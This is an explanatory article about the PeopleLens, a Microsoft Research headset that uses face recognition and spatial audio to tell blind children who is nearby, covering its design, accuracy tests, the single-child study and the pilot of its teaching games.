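# The PeopleLens: a head-worn AI system that tells blind children who is near them

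## The first studies and the working headset, 2017 to 2020

The PeopleLens is a research prototype that helps blind people, especially children, work out who is around them. The user wears a headset with cameras, and software finds and identifies the people nearby. When the user turns toward someone, small speakers play that person's name so that it seems to come from where the person is. A team at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England, built the system and tried it first with blind adults, then with blind children at home and at school.

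Cecily Morrison led the project with Ed Cutrell, of Microsoft's laboratory in Redmond, Washington, and Martin Grayson led the design and engineering of the device. Morrison researches artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. According to her biography in Morrison, Cutrell and colleagues (2021), *PeopleLens*, she is interested in tools and models that let people extend their own capabilities. Her son has been blind since birth. In *Using AI, people who are blind are able to find familiar faces*, Microsoft's feature article on the project, she talked about his joining the trials. He was seven at the time.

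### Blind children and their classmates

A blind child who walks into a classroom knows only who is talking, while a sighted child can see at a glance who is there. In *Enabling meaningful use of AI-infused educational technologies for children with blindness*, Morrison, Cutrell and colleagues (2021) describe the social difficulties that can follow. A child who is unsure where a listener stands may speak in the wrong direction, or lay their head on the table and look bored while listening closely. Some children with excellent language keep returning to a favourite subject. Many blind children find it hard to make and keep friends of their own age, though they want them intensely.

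A teacher, an assistant or a parent often describes the room to the child and says who is in it. Morrison, Cutrell and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that this is practical, but they say it leaves the child in a "teaching assistance bubble", with an adult between them and their classmates. Their paper, *Social Sensemaking with AI*, is the main technical and design account of the PeopleLens.

Social difficulties can start in infancy. Pring and Tadic (2010), in *The Cognitive and Behavioral Manifestations of Blindness in Children*, point out that sighted babies and their parents share interest in things largely by looking. A blind baby may go still to listen, and a parent can easily miss this sign of interest. In Pring and Tadic's own study, 15 children aged 6 to 12 with visual impairments from birth had average or better grammar and vocabulary but were weaker at using language for conversation.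 They add that blind children can develop without any social difficulty, and that some who have difficulties early on catch up later.

The project's papers rely on a comparison with autism but word it differently. Grayson, Thieme and colleagues wrote in *A Dynamic AI System for Extending the Capabilities of Blind People* (2020) that two-thirds of children born blind are diagnosable with autism. *Social Sensemaking with AI* makes the weaker claim that the same fraction of blind children "show behavioral similarities" to sighted children with autism, citing a 2005 book edited by the psychologist Linda Pring. The paper on educational technologies, which Pring co-wrote, puts the proportion meeting the criteria for autism at between one-third and two-thirds.

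*Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children*, a 2020 review by Molinaro, Micheletti and colleagues, who were outside the project, examined 100 studies and reported estimates from 2% to 50% among visually impaired children, compared with 1% to 2% of sighted children in Europe. Two of the studies looked only at children blind from birth who had no neurological damage or other impairment. Their rates correspond to five children out of 24 and four out of 17. Two-thirds is therefore a poor figure to quote as a rate of diagnosis, but it is easier to defend as a rough estimate of how many blind children behave in ways that resemble autism.

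Researchers also disagree about the cause. Lack of sight may disrupt the early exchanges from which social skills grow, brain damage or a genetic condition may cause both the blindness and the autism, or both explanations may apply. The cause is harder to establish because common autism scales include items that depend directly on sight. Dale, Sakkalou and colleagues adapted one standard assessment for visually impaired children only recently, in *Modification and Validation of an Autism Observational Assessment Including ADOS-2®* (2024). *Visual Health in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2025) still described the cause as controversial. The dispute affects what to expect from a device like the PeopleLens, which can supply missing information about other people and so has most to offer children whose difficulties come from lacking that information.

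### From Rio to social sensemaking

In early 2016 senior leaders at Microsoft asked for AI systems that would do more than fetch sports scores or identify objects. Morrison and Cutrell responded with Project Tokyo, which led to the PeopleLens but did not begin with children. They chose to develop it with blind people, who are often early users of new technology.

Thieme, Bennett and colleagues began by observing two athletes and four spectators, all blind or with low vision, during a week at the 2016 Paralympic Games in Rio de Janeiro. Their paper, *I can do everything but see!* (2018), reports on that week and the 35 hours of film it produced. One athlete, whom they call Tim, had half an hour to find his departure gate at a British airport. He enlarged an overhead sign with his phone and checked the direction with a man whose yellow vest suggested he was airport staff. He then mistook a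 high table of people with laptops for a help desk and walked into a dead end. He estimated that the trip took twenty minutes longer than it should have. In another scene, a blind couple looked for a café table using his remaining sight and the taps of her cane.

Thieme and colleagues call this triangulation, which means checking one cue against another until a guess is reliable enough to act on. They concluded that technology should add a cue to the process and help blind people find and manage human helpers without replacing them. The material is detailed but narrow. Tim appears in 26 of the 35 hours, and the researchers arranged some of the outings.

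*Imagining Artificial Intelligence Applications with People with Visual Disabilities using Tactile Ideation* (Morrison, Cutrell and colleagues, 2017) describes the workshops that followed. The researchers asked six participants in Cambridge and eight in Bangalore what sixth sense or superpower they would like to have. Participants passed objects round to explain their wishes, then imagined using somebody else's chosen sense in a particular place, such as a temple or an office. Of the 66 ideas the researchers counted, 62 related to visual disability, and 40 of those mentioned people. A British participant said of networking events that "you know people are in the room, but you don't know where". An Indian participant wanted to know which relatives were at home before going to look for a cousin. Several pointed out, with some humour, that recognising people would also make it possible to avoid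 them.

The exercise probably shaped that result. In a second session, held only in Cambridge, the same participants received a set of imaginary components, including a person recogniser and a room mapper, and craft materials to build with. They all made navigation or mapping tools, and one explained that maps were more fun to make. Participants showed an interest in people when they talked about a sense they wished for, but not when they had to build something, so the workshops are better evidence of what blind people want to know than of which device they would choose.

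The team took the idea of social sensemaking from these studies. It means working out who is present, where they are and what they are doing, well enough to interact with them. "Sensemaking" is a term from organisational psychology for how people come to understand a shared situation. A blind person who expects a colleague at a meeting and then hears that colleague's distinctive ringtone has two cues that agree, and may feel sure enough to walk over and say hello. Morrison and colleagues meant their system to provide more such cues and to leave the interpretation to the person.

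That set it apart from most AI aids of the time, which handled single requests. A user of Seeing AI, Microsoft's phone app for blind people, can photograph the name on a conference-room door and hear it read out. The task ends there, and the answer is right or wrong. Knowing who is in a room is different, because people arrive, leave and turn round, and the user may want the information for many reasons. The team later used the term open-ended AI for a system that supplies a continuous stream of information for users to apply as they choose.

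### How the headset worked

The engineers started from the first HoloLens, a Microsoft headset that projects holograms into the wearer's view, and removed its display. Without the lenses, the device was lighter, it no longer blocked whatever sight the wearer had, and conversation felt more natural for the person opposite. They needed the cameras, the sensors that track head movement, and the speakers, which sit above the ears and leave them open to the sounds of the room.

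The headset had three greyscale cameras that together covered almost 160 degrees, and a colour camera in the centre that gave a sharper picture of what lay ahead. It sent the images over Wi-Fi to a server box, which in one version was a knee-high black chest. The box held two TitanX graphics processors with 24 gigabytes of memory each. The wearer could walk about freely, but the chest had to be taken to every home and school.

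A pose model on the server first found the position and posture of everyone in the image. The software used each pose to locate the head, then cropped the face and passed it to an identity model, which returned a set of possible identities. Two more models used the poses to estimate where each person was looking and what they were doing. Because the system detected bodies before faces, it could still register someone whose back was turned.

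The system combined all these results into a continuous record of the people within four metres of the wearer on every side, including behind, where no camera pointed. It updated the record 12 to 15 times a second and the sound 60 times a second. The faster rate matters because the PeopleLens used spatial audio, which is sound processed to seem to come from a particular point around the listener. To keep a name aligned with a person as the wearer's head turns, the software has to recalculate the direction of the sound for each new head position. The gap between corrections is about 17 milliseconds at 60 updates a second, compared with about 83 at 12.

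The version for adults had a rotating controller on the wrist and three listening modes. One click gave an overview, starting with the number of people the system had detected. Each twist of the controller then gave the next person's name or "unknown", their rough position, and the time since they were last seen. A double click made the system play a name whenever the wearer faced someone. A triple click started a quiet sweep from left to right at regular intervals, with one sound for each person and no names.

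The overview suited adults who had told the team that constantly turning their heads to collect names felt socially awkward. Peter Bosher, a blind audio engineer who helped with the early sound design, liked the sounds that guide the wearer's gaze toward a face. He told Microsoft he was never sure what was "the sensible angle for your head to be at".

Comments like these show only that some adults found the idea useful. Grayson and colleagues wrote that the system enables blind people to develop their communication skills and be more confident socially, but their short paper, written to accompany a conference demonstration, contains no measurements of either. By then the team had begun to shift its focus to children, for whom it would simplify the controls and settle on different sounds and lights.

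### Keeping track of people

Each camera frame produced a new set of detections that were not linked to those in the previous frame. To link them, the people tracker either attached each new detection to a person already on record or opened a new entry. Morrison and colleagues describe the tracker as a heuristic algorithm, meaning that it used practical rules of thumb, each of which had a drawback.

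The tracker relied mostly on direction to decide whether detections were of the same person, because distance estimates from a flat image were unreliable and varied from frame to frame. It combined detections that lay on or close to the same line from the wearer's head. This kept it from counting one child as several at different distances, but risked merging two children who stood one behind the other.

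The tracker kept each person on record for ten seconds after last detecting them, so that people on the right weren't deleted whenever the wearer looked left. The unwanted result was what the team called "ghosts". A child who had left the room could stay on record for ten seconds, or 120 to 150 updates, in a place where nobody was standing.

Large groups slowed the system, and the lower frame rate made the tracker's predictions less accurate, so the team set a limit of eight people. It also preferred those people to stay fairly still and in front of the wearer, while the wearer moved. A school lunch hall meets none of these conditions. The team later wrote games that did meet them, to teach children social attention, the skill of directing one's attention to others and drawing theirs.

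### The baseline test

In *Social Sensemaking with AI*, Morrison and colleagues tested the vision software on footage of children. The 19 recordings showed 18 children in four ordinary school activities, such as eating lunch and entering a classroom, and lasted 14 minutes and 8 seconds in total. The team compared the software's output for each frame with labels showing who was there. The results describe one prototype, which used a pose method from 2017 and an identity model from 2018. They don't show how well current face recognition or the later, lighter headset works.

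The test measured precision and recall. Precision is the share of the software's answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the people present whom the software finds or, in the naming test, names correctly.

| Task, per frame | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting that a person is present | 97% | 79% |
| Naming the person | 22% | 18% |

If children appear 100 times across a set of frames, 79% recall means the software finds 79 appearances and misses 21. At 97% precision, it makes about 81 detections, of which only two or three are false. Naming is far less accurate. The software gets 18 names right, but 22% precision means it offers about 82 names, so about 64 are wrong. The number of names is close to the number of detections, which would fit a test in which the identity model named almost every body the software found, however doubtful the match. The working headset, by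 contrast, could play a sound for an unidentified person.

A wearer can rely on many frames, so a poor score per frame could still become a good one within about a second. If each frame had an independent 18% chance of giving the right name, the chance of at least one right name in *n* frames would be 1 − 0.82ⁿ. This is 63% after five frames and 91% after twelve, or about one second of use.

But the frames are not independent, because images taken a twelfth of a second apart show a face at nearly the same angle and in nearly the same light. If a child is looking down at a lunch tray, recognition is likely to fail in all twelve frames. In the extreme case, if every frame gives the same result as the first, the chance of a correct name after one second is still 18%.

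Low precision is a separate problem because the system must pick the right name from among the wrong ones. Twelve frames at the test's rates would yield about two correct names and eight incorrect ones. A simple vote picks the right child if the errors are spread over eight different children, but picks the wrong one if the model keeps confusing Jane with one classmate. In that case, more frames only make the mistake look more certain. Readers cannot tell from the published averages which pattern was more common.

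Morrison and colleagues state that their per-frame figures leave out the gains from tracking and interaction design, which they found much harder to measure. Part of that gain would come from the wearer, who can turn toward a face until the central camera has a clear view of it, which gives the identity model a better picture. The accuracy a wearer experienced could therefore have been well above the per-frame figures or close to them, and the test results do not show which.

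## Designing the experience with one blind boy, 2021

The recordings of school activities were useful for testing the software, but not for learning what a blind child would do with the names it supplied. To find that out, Morrison and colleagues spent seven months working with one boy, his family and his school. They presented the work in 2021 as *Social Sensemaking with AI* at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. They call the boy TH, with permission from him and his immediate family, according to their magazine article on the PeopleLens.

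TH was twelve, had been blind from birth and could perceive only light. He went to an independent mainstream school, loved mathematics and coding, and could travel on his own. Finding his friends at school and talking with them was harder. His family kept encouraging him to say hello to people and to lift his head off the desk when they spoke to him. He struggled to have a long conversation without bringing up technology.

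The team chose a single child because putting face recognition into a school raised technical and ethical problems, and they thought it more responsible to start with one family they could work with closely. They already knew the family, as TH had helped them design another product over four years. He therefore understood that a research device might never go on sale.

TH began by attending three monthly sessions of an hour and a half in the laboratory with his mother. He then wore the headset in four sessions elsewhere, first at a Sunday lunch with seven adults, then for 45 minutes at school with three classmates, and finally in two of his drama classes. Outside the laboratory, he used it for less than three hours in all.

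### A system without a fixed task

A child who walks into a classroom may want to join a friend, ask for help or behave suitably for whoever is there. No designer could list all these aims in advance, so the team made the PeopleLens open-ended and left TH to decide how to use the information about who was nearby.

Morrison has described this as a general aim for AI. In Microsoft's feature on Project Tokyo, she presented the future of AI as resources for people to use as they see fit, rather than finished systems for specific tasks. "I don't need a label on you," she said, because she could offer "a system that you can take and adapt to yourself". In *CHI 2021*, a Microsoft Research post about the company's accessibility papers at the conference, she spoke of "shifting the power from a researcher to those users".

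The prototype met this aim only in part. It did not learn from TH or adjust to him, so he had to adapt to it. The researchers also had to learn a great deal about him before they could decide which sounds he should hear. He had much less choice about what information he got than about how he used it.

Morrison and colleagues compare the relationship they wanted between TH and the PeopleLens to a deaf person's relationship with a cochlear implant, which becomes useful through long training in a different way of hearing. They also borrow the term "cognitive extender", meaning something that improves a person's thinking only while it is present. By that definition, the PeopleLens could succeed even if TH learned nothing lasting from it.

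Designing for this kind of use is difficult because nobody knows beforehand exactly what the system will be able to do. In *Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design*, Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues (2020) traced the special difficulty of designing with AI to uncertainty about a system's capabilities and the complexity of its output. Morrison and colleagues use "capability uncertainty" for both. A designer can sketch a button and know how it will behave, but with the PeopleLens the result also depended on the lighting, how crowded the room was, reflections and the photographs used to train the face recognition.

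Morrison and colleagues therefore followed a process they credit to Yang and colleagues, which separates prototyping the AI from prototyping the experience of using it. Designers take a working system into carefully arranged real situations and make their decisions there, before settling what the product will be. This takes far more work than paper sketches, because someone must first build the system. It also showed that TH himself was a source of uncertainty, which no test of the software could have revealed.

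### Fewer sounds

In the first laboratory session, TH tried three functions one at a time. The first spoke a person's name when he looked at them. The second played a sound from the direction of anyone who looked at him, and the third played a continuous sound that followed the nearest person within conversational distance. The researchers asked him to recall the previous day and say when each function would have helped, while his mother prompted him with objects he knew by touch. He thought of many occasions, but he mostly wanted to combine the functions and repeatedly asked, "Can I have it all at the same time?"

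In the second session, a wrist controller gave the boy access to everything the prototype could do, as he had wished, including a count of the people looking at him and an overview of everyone it was tracking. He wanted the information but found it tiring to process, especially the social information, which he did not usually take into account. By the end he had flopped on the floor, exhausted. According to Microsoft Research, he had wanted all the information his sighted peers had, but realised that he needed whatever would help him focus on the interactions he wanted.

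The team cut the experience down to one main function. The headset now spoke a name only when TH looked directly at someone. Morrison and colleagues call this approach low information density. Because TH was learning several unfamiliar sounds at once, one tiring afternoon is weak evidence of how much a child could handle after weeks of practice, but it was a good reason not to start him on all of them.

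The third session exposed a problem with the simpler version. TH had to point his head at a face to hear a name, and he could not see where the faces were. The team added sounds to guide him:

- A "bump", a short percussive sound, came from the direction of each body the system detected. The system could produce bumps faster than names, so TH quickly learned where people were, even those with their backs to him.
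- A name followed the bump if the system knew the person and could identify them. If it had not done so within a tenth of a second, TH heard a click.
- If he stayed on the click for two seconds, a further sound guided his head up or down towards the face.

The paper describes the guiding sound as a stretching elastic band in one place and as woodblocks in another. The pitch of the woodblocks changed when TH's head was too high or too low, and he heard a clear snap when he had centred on a face.

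When TH followed these cues and turned to a face, the software had a better chance of naming the person. The person also saw him turn to look at them, which sighted people take as a sign that somebody wants to talk. Morrison and colleagues argue that users of an open-ended system mainly need to understand how to get better results from it, and that this helps them more than an explanation of how it works.

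### Lights for the other person

When TH wore the headset outside the laboratory, the researchers noticed people moving around in front of him to help it identify them. These people couldn't tell whether it had worked, because neither TH nor the device gave them any sign. A spoken announcement would have told them, but TH felt awkward about others hearing his audio, so the team added a semicircular strip of lights to the top of the headset instead.

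In the first version, which TH wore with his three classmates, a separate light followed each person the system was tracking. With several lights on at once, nobody could tell which was theirs. In the final version, a single white light followed the nearest person and turned green when TH heard that person's name. Communication partners, the project's term for the people the wearer interacts with, could now see whether the system had found them and move if it had not.

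In the drama classes, the researchers saw children and adults use the light to get seen, and occasionally to hide, which is good evidence that some of them understood it. The light was less useful to people further away, because the cameras could detect a child across the group but the strip showed only the position of somebody closer.

### The classroom scene that never took place

TH first wanted to try the finished design in the school lunch hall, which held more than a hundred people and was too much for the system. He then chose a busy classroom, and Morrison and colleagues use his idea to show how the parts should work together.

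In the scenario, TH walks into a classroom he knows well and hears three bumps ahead to his left. No names follow, so he guesses that three children are at the whiteboard with their backs to him. He turns his head to the right and hears scattered bumps, probably from children reading at their desks with their heads down. Further right, he hears a bump followed by the name Jane. TH clicks his tongue, listens to the echo and works out that she is near a wall, perhaps by the coat rack.

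TH is really looking for Oscar, to tell him about a new Lego set. He heads for Oscar's usual seat, where the woodblocks prompt him to look down. Oscar sees from the light that the headset has found him but he is off to one side, so he shifts over. TH hears Oscar's name, realises that Oscar must be sitting down, pulls up a chair and takes out a Lego figure.

The team never ran this scene, because they did not want to disrupt a lesson if the technology went wrong. Their magazine article retells the scene but leaves that out. The scene describes open-ended use very clearly, since TH supplies most of the meaning himself from his knowledge of the room, his hearing and his classmates' habits.

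It also assumes that the system works well. TH takes a bump without a name to mean that somebody is facing away or looking down, but the software may equally have failed to recognise a child who is facing him. Given the naming errors in the baseline test, he would often have had to consider that possibility. A full classroom would also have far exceeded the tracker's limit of eight people.

### What TH did with it at school

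During the design sessions, TH said the PeopleLens should mainly help him find his friends, but at school he used it to keep track of his teachers.

TH's session with his classmates began with a search-and-rescue game, in which he had to find the other three children and bring them to a safe zone. Then all four sat round a square table and tried to build the longest bridge they could out of Lego. Two teaching assistants, the class teacher, the head of special educational provision, TH's mother and the researchers were around the edges of the room. TH did not look at the other children when he spoke to them. He called out greetings to the adults as they came and went, and when he heard the door open, he used the headset to work out who had left.

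TH's mother was not surprised. "Knowing where the adults are keeps you from getting in trouble," she said. Adults often told him off, and he felt watched without knowing who was watching.

The seating offers a simpler explanation that fits with hers. TH already knew where his classmates were, because they were sitting at the same table and talking. The adults were moving about, often silently, so the headset could give him more new information about them. His behaviour in that room does not show that he had lost interest in finding friends.

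TH and his mother easily imagined uses for the device, but they did not foresee this one. Morrison and colleagues conclude that an open-ended system's capabilities come partly from the person using it, and that asking people what they lack, or what superpower they would like, will not reveal those capabilities in advance. That is a criticism of their own earlier workshops, which had begun with the superpower question.

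### Before and after

The paper's strongest claims are about how TH held himself in conversation, and are based on a comparison of two scenes. The first took place at the opening laboratory session, when he was not wearing the headset. While a researcher explained the plan for the day, TH leaned down with his head slightly turned and handled the objects in front of him. He lifted his head to say that he did not want the project limited to places with super-fast Wi-Fi, then interrupted the reply to say more about Wi-Fi. He kept his head in his hand for the rest of the conversation, although his mother repeatedly prompted him by touch to sit up.

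In the second scene, TH wore the headset at the family lunch. An engineer whom the paper calls Philip was about to switch on a new feature. As Philip approached, TH turned towards him and asked a question. TH looked slightly away while he listened, then turned back to ask a follow-up question.

His relatives noticed the change. His grandmother said that before, "it was the ear that was talking to me", and that now it was his whole person. His father said that TH used to say somebody's name and hope for the best, but now he would "turn, find them, and kind of look at them" before trying to speak.

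These people knew TH well, and their accounts agree. But the two scenes differ in much more than the headset. In the first, in a laboratory at the start of the project, TH was listening to instructions with his hands full. In the second, at a family lunch some months later, he was talking about a new piece of technology, his favourite subject. He might well have asked an engineer follow-up questions without the headset. The researchers also chose which two scenes to compare, and everyone at the lunch knew what the headset was for.

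A fairer comparison would have kept the setting and company the same, for instance by switching the sounds on and off during one meal. Even then, the results would have come from one boy whose family was enthusiastic about the technology and who had years of experience with the team.

Morrison and colleagues anticipate objections of this kind. Their paper is research through design, a method in which researchers learn by making something and reflecting on how people use it, and they state that a full evaluation would come later. This is a sound defence of their design decisions, because one child's exhaustion can show that an interface demands too much, and if a row of lights confuses him, that can be reason enough to change it. It is a weaker defence of their abstract's claim that the system "enabled a blind child to extend his own capabilities", which is about the device's effect.

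### The side-to-side movement

At the lunch TH also began shifting his head slightly from side to side so that the headset repeated the name of the person he was talking to, which nobody had designed for. The team counted these movements with an automatic search of the headset's motion data.

| Session | Minutes of use | Head movements | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family lunch | 54 | 28 | 1.9 minutes |
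| First drama class | 24 | 14 | 1.7 minutes |
| Second drama class | 23 | 16 | 1.4 minutes |

This puzzled the researchers, because TH could easily tell by ear who was speaking to him in a one-to-one conversation. He was unaware of the habit and could not explain it. Morrison and colleagues offer several hypotheses. He sometimes made the movement when trying, successfully, to get eye contact. He also made it when several people were close together and he was moving his attention between them.

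Their most ambitious suggestion is that he was refreshing his memory of who was where. Blind children can find it hard to keep their attention on things outside themselves, and a child who loses track of the other person may also lose the topic. Hearing the name again from that person's direction could remind the child where they are.

The paper supports this idea with the timing, saying that about two minutes is the span of working memory, the small store of information a person keeps in mind while using it. This argument is weak because psychologists generally find that unrehearsed information fades from working memory within seconds, and an average interval does not show that the movements were evenly spaced.

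TH may also simply have been moving his head to locate the sounds, as people do, or to check a device that sometimes got names wrong. The counts cannot separate these explanations, because the headset recorded his movements only while he was wearing it. If he had worn it for an hour with the sound off, the team would have known how often he moved his head that way without hearing a name.

### Names without groups

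TH did not normally join in drama, where twenty children moved about in a large open space with no furniture to help him find his way. The team gave him jobs, first delivering props to particular classmates and then building a Lego map of where everyone was. After that he could explore or join in as he liked. The map could have been a useful test of what he had learned from the headset, but the paper does not report how accurate it was.

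When TH was left to explore in drama, he walked through the middle of groups and ignored anyone who did not interest him, even though the headset was identifying people as he went. Morrison and colleagues speculate that the situation was too complex. At lunch he could concentrate on looking at a familiar adult while speaking, but in drama he needed to know what a group is, how close people stand to one another and how to start a conversation, most of which sighted children learn by watching.

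The design may have contributed. A sighted person can tell that four children in a circle are a group by seeing which way they are facing. TH heard a few bumps and one name at a time. The vision software estimated where people were looking, but the final version for TH left that information out to keep the sounds simple. This made the headset bearable at lunch but may have made it less useful in the gym.

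*The Ambivalent Experience of Eye Contact for People with Visual Impairments* (Wieland, Koch and Sedlmair, 2026) makes a related criticism of a set of devices that includes the PeopleLens. It says that such systems often remain "signal-centric", replacing a missing visual cue while neglecting the social practice around it, and so risk reproducing sighted people's norms about gaze. TH's drama classes fit the first part of that criticism well, because he had the signal but could not tell from it that he was interrupting.

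### Face recognition at school

The system could have identified 30 children at TH's school. The parents of 23 agreed to let it learn their child's face from photographs, which the team discarded as soon as the training was finished. For the other seven, TH could still hear a sound but not a name, so he had to recognise them in some other way.

If consent was refused, TH therefore did not hear the child's name, but the cameras still captured the child. The software had to examine a child's face before it could treat that child as unknown. It also had to keep some numerical record of the 23 faces it had learned to recognise them. Morrison and colleagues explain what happened to the photographs but not what happened to that record.

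The researchers had filmed the laboratory sessions, the lunch and the session with three classmates, but in the drama classes they recorded no video or sound, either from the headset or from a separate camera. Instead, they saved the movements of TH's head and the positions of the bodies around him, which they could replay as anonymous figures, and two of them took notes. The system avoided storing images, times or locations that somebody could misuse. This protected the class, but without video nobody could check afterwards how often the headset had given TH the right name.

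The team also considered that the software might fail to recognise a child with a facial anomaly. Such a child could have gone unnamed while TH greeted everyone else, even with a parent's consent. The team had no technical remedy, but they asked teachers to watch for anyone the headset recognised only some of the time, and prepared a plan to collect data and deal with the problem quickly.

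## Games for teaching social attention, 2021

In drama, TH walked through the middle of groups even though the headset was telling him who was there. Most of the other children who tried early versions of the PeopleLens had also missed things that sighted children learn by watching, for example, that people often look at you because they want to talk, or that you walk round a group and not through it. Morrison and colleagues concluded that names and positions were of little use to a child who had never learned what they are for. They also noticed that children grasped these ideas quite quickly through simple, structured activities, so they wrote a set of games, which they presented in 2021 at ASSETS, a conference on computing and accessibility.

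The team also wanted a curriculum because it was planning a study of six to nine months in which teachers and parents would run the sessions with no researcher present. An earlier project, Torino, had shown that this was possible. Torino was a physical programming language for blind children that came with a curriculum, and 75 children used it in 30 schools and other settings. To write the PeopleLens curriculum, the team brought together a professor of psychology, a speech and language therapist and a researcher who knew the headset well.

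### Social attention and the PeopleMap

Morrison and colleagues use "social attention" to mean only a child's skill at directing their own attention and other people's. Psychologists use the term more broadly, including for the wish to engage with other people and the behaviour that coordinates attention between them. Many blind children have to wait for others to come over and say who they are, so they get little practice at choosing whom to talk to.

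The games deal mainly with the spatial part of social attention. A sighted child can single out one person in a busy room by looking, but a blind child needs another way to concentrate on one place and what is happening there. The team took its account of how to do this from orientation and mobility training, which teaches blind people to find their way around. The child builds a mental map of the people nearby, which the team calls a PeopleMap.

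To keep the map useful, the child has to know who is on it and where, and update it when anyone moves, including the child. If Jane is on the left and the child makes a quarter turn to the left, Jane is straight ahead, although she has not moved. The headset supplied names and directions, but the child had to remember them and work out what had changed.

### The two modules

There are 17 games in two modules. The first module is for a few people sitting round a table or in a circle. Children start by linking people to places, then follow changes as players move, and finally use the map to respond to others. The team took these games from speech therapists' manuals and online directories of children's games. One is "Who stole the cookie from the cookie jar?", which younger children might play in class anyway.

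The second module is one search-and-rescue game with several levels and a richer set of sounds. The child has to seek people out, join two who are already together, and briefly turn away from a small group and then return to it. In the final level, the child is cracking codes to get a radio working when someone calls for help. On the way to the rescue, the child hears another sound, from a person, a baby or an animal, and has time to save only one. The child practises choosing between interactions, and the learning aims include doing so according to social norms.

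Teachers and parents received a printed booklet that gave each game's aim, tips, ways to make it harder and criteria for finishing it. When they picked a game on a tablet, the app loaded the sounds for that game. The team encouraged them to give every child a turn with the headset, blindfolding sighted players, so that the children would see it as interesting technology for everyone and the blind child would not stand out.

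### Maestro

Maestro is one of the first games. The players sit round a table facing the child, who gives each of them a sound to make. Whenever the child turns to a player, that player makes their sound. The child conducts a piece of music by turning from one player to another in any order.

The 11-year-old in the pilot study played a music game in several ways. At first, everybody played a percussion instrument when he looked at them. Later, each player had one note on a xylophone, and he tried to play a tune. This was much harder because he had to know where the player with the next note was before he turned. The group also tried playing a note once or repeating it until he looked away.

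For a seven-year-old, the educator replaced the sounds with songs on an MP3 player, each chosen to represent the person holding the player. He had to keep facing that person to hear the whole song, so this version gave him practice in keeping his attention on one person, whereas the xylophone tune required switching attention quickly.

In both versions, the child learns to connect a name with a place and learns that turning towards somebody gets a response. The second lesson is hard for a blind child to learn in ordinary life because sighted people often respond to a look silently, by looking back or smiling, whereas Maestro makes the response audible.

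The game also suited the people tracker. The few players at a table naturally sit fairly still in front of the wearer and mostly face the cameras. Even in Shuffling Tornado, where players swap places and the child works out the new order, they stand in a semicircle in front of the child so that the cameras can follow the swap. An educator who set up a game as the booklet described did not need to understand the software.

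### The pilot study

Three boys tried the games with educators recruited from a network that had taken part in earlier technology research. All three boys read braille, worked at the expected level for their age and had other diagnoses, which for the oldest included autism.

| Age | Setting | Time wearing the headset | Period of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Home | 90 minutes | 55 days |
| 11 | School | 67 minutes | 43 days |
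| 13 | Home | 113 minutes | 69 days |

The boys wore the PeopleLens for a total of four and a half hours, and each averaged only about a minute and a half a day. The games typically lasted two to five minutes, and the educators spent more time talking about them or waiting for a natural moment to play, such as somebody coming into the room. Covid-19 restrictions cut the time further and prevented all but the 11-year-old from playing at school. The 13-year-old, who had used the PeopleLens before, worked on the second module, while the younger boys stayed with the first.

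Before drawing conclusions about skills, the team used a short questionnaire to check whether the boys were interested in other people. The boys scored between 3 and 3.75 out of 4 for social interest, which suggests that any difficulties were not due to a lack of interest.

The educators rated six statements from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning strong agreement:

| Statement | Age 7 | Age 11 | Age 13 | Average |
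|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful for teaching social interaction | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Helps blind children interact with peers | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.33 |
| Does *not* help communication partners | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Difficult to use as a teacher | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.33 |
| Games easy to follow as a teacher | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.67 |
| Would use it again with other learners | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The statement that scored 1.67 is negative, so the low score means that the educators thought the PeopleLens did help the people talking to the child. Morrison and colleagues nevertheless cite the score as though it showed a weakness when they suggest that the games should do more for sighted classmates. They may well be right about the classmates, but this rating is evidence against their suggestion.

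The scores are very favourable, but they come from three adults who had agreed to a demanding study, and the 13-year-old's educator was his parent. They are better evidence that the games were easy to follow, which an educator can judge directly, than that the device helps blind children in general.

### What went wrong

The system sometimes recorded the same person twice, and the boy then heard an extra bump, the sound that signals a person nearby. This happened about 2.5 times a minute on average in the first module and 6 times a minute in the second, where people moved around. A wearer who hears an extra bump every ten seconds has to keep wondering whether someone has arrived.

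Movement is a likely cause, but probably not the only one. Most games had no extra sounds and a few had many, often on the same day, so the team suspected that some room arrangements did not suit the cameras. Of the three children, only the 13-year-old reached the second module, so the difference between the modules may be partly due to his home.

The worst failure came in Shuffling Tornado. To fit the game into a family home, the seven-year-old's educator had made a small, sensible change and had him play at a table against a wall. The players therefore swapped places behind him, where no camera pointed. The tracker left them in their old positions, and the headset spoke the wrong names. This confused the boy, because he could smell who was really there. The adults in Rio had also had a second cue to compare with the headset's, but a child who is just learning what the names mean can't easily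 decide which cue to believe.

The server was a nuisance throughout. It came in a wheeled case, it could take ten minutes to set up after storage, and its parts had to be switched on in a particular order. Its size and weight kept educators from trying other things they had in mind.

The team also left out the outward-facing lights it had developed with TH, because it could not certify a suitable battery for use without a researcher present. The lights are hardly needed in Maestro, where everyone knows that a turn of the head is the cue to play. Without them, though, someone talking with the wearer after the game would have had to guess whether the headset had detected them.

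### What the educators noticed

The 11-year-old's educator wrote that he had "definitely developed the idea" of facing somebody and looking up when either of them was talking. The seven-year-old's educator described a more basic change, saying the experience "inserted the idea that people exist in space". This boy also spoke more fluently when he had somebody's attention. The oldest got better at switching between people and at moving his head up or down to meet their gaze.

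All the educators distinguished between information the boys already knew how to use and ideas that were new to them. The boys could use names immediately, but they needed concerted practice to learn that somebody looking at them might want to talk, and to respond. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that awareness came first and that the boys did not develop a general skill during the pilot.

That makes the remark about people existing in space interesting but hard to interpret. One adult was describing what a seven-year-old had understood after wearing the headset for an hour and a half over eight weeks. The adult had also spent those weeks teaching him about where people were, and might have seen some of the same change if they had played the games without the headset.

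Morrison and colleagues wanted to find out what educators would count as success before choosing a measure, so they did not test whether the boys faced people more often when not wearing the device, whether any change lasted, or whether the boys made friends. For later work, they suggest comparing each child with himself, by filming him in an everyday activity before and after the games and counting particular skills. They are wary of standard questionnaires, partly because it can be painful for a lonely child to be asked whether he has a friend. Their caution is understandable, but friendship was one of the main reasons for building the PeopleLens, and counting head turns would not show whether the device had helped children make friends.

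### Whose idea of good conversation?

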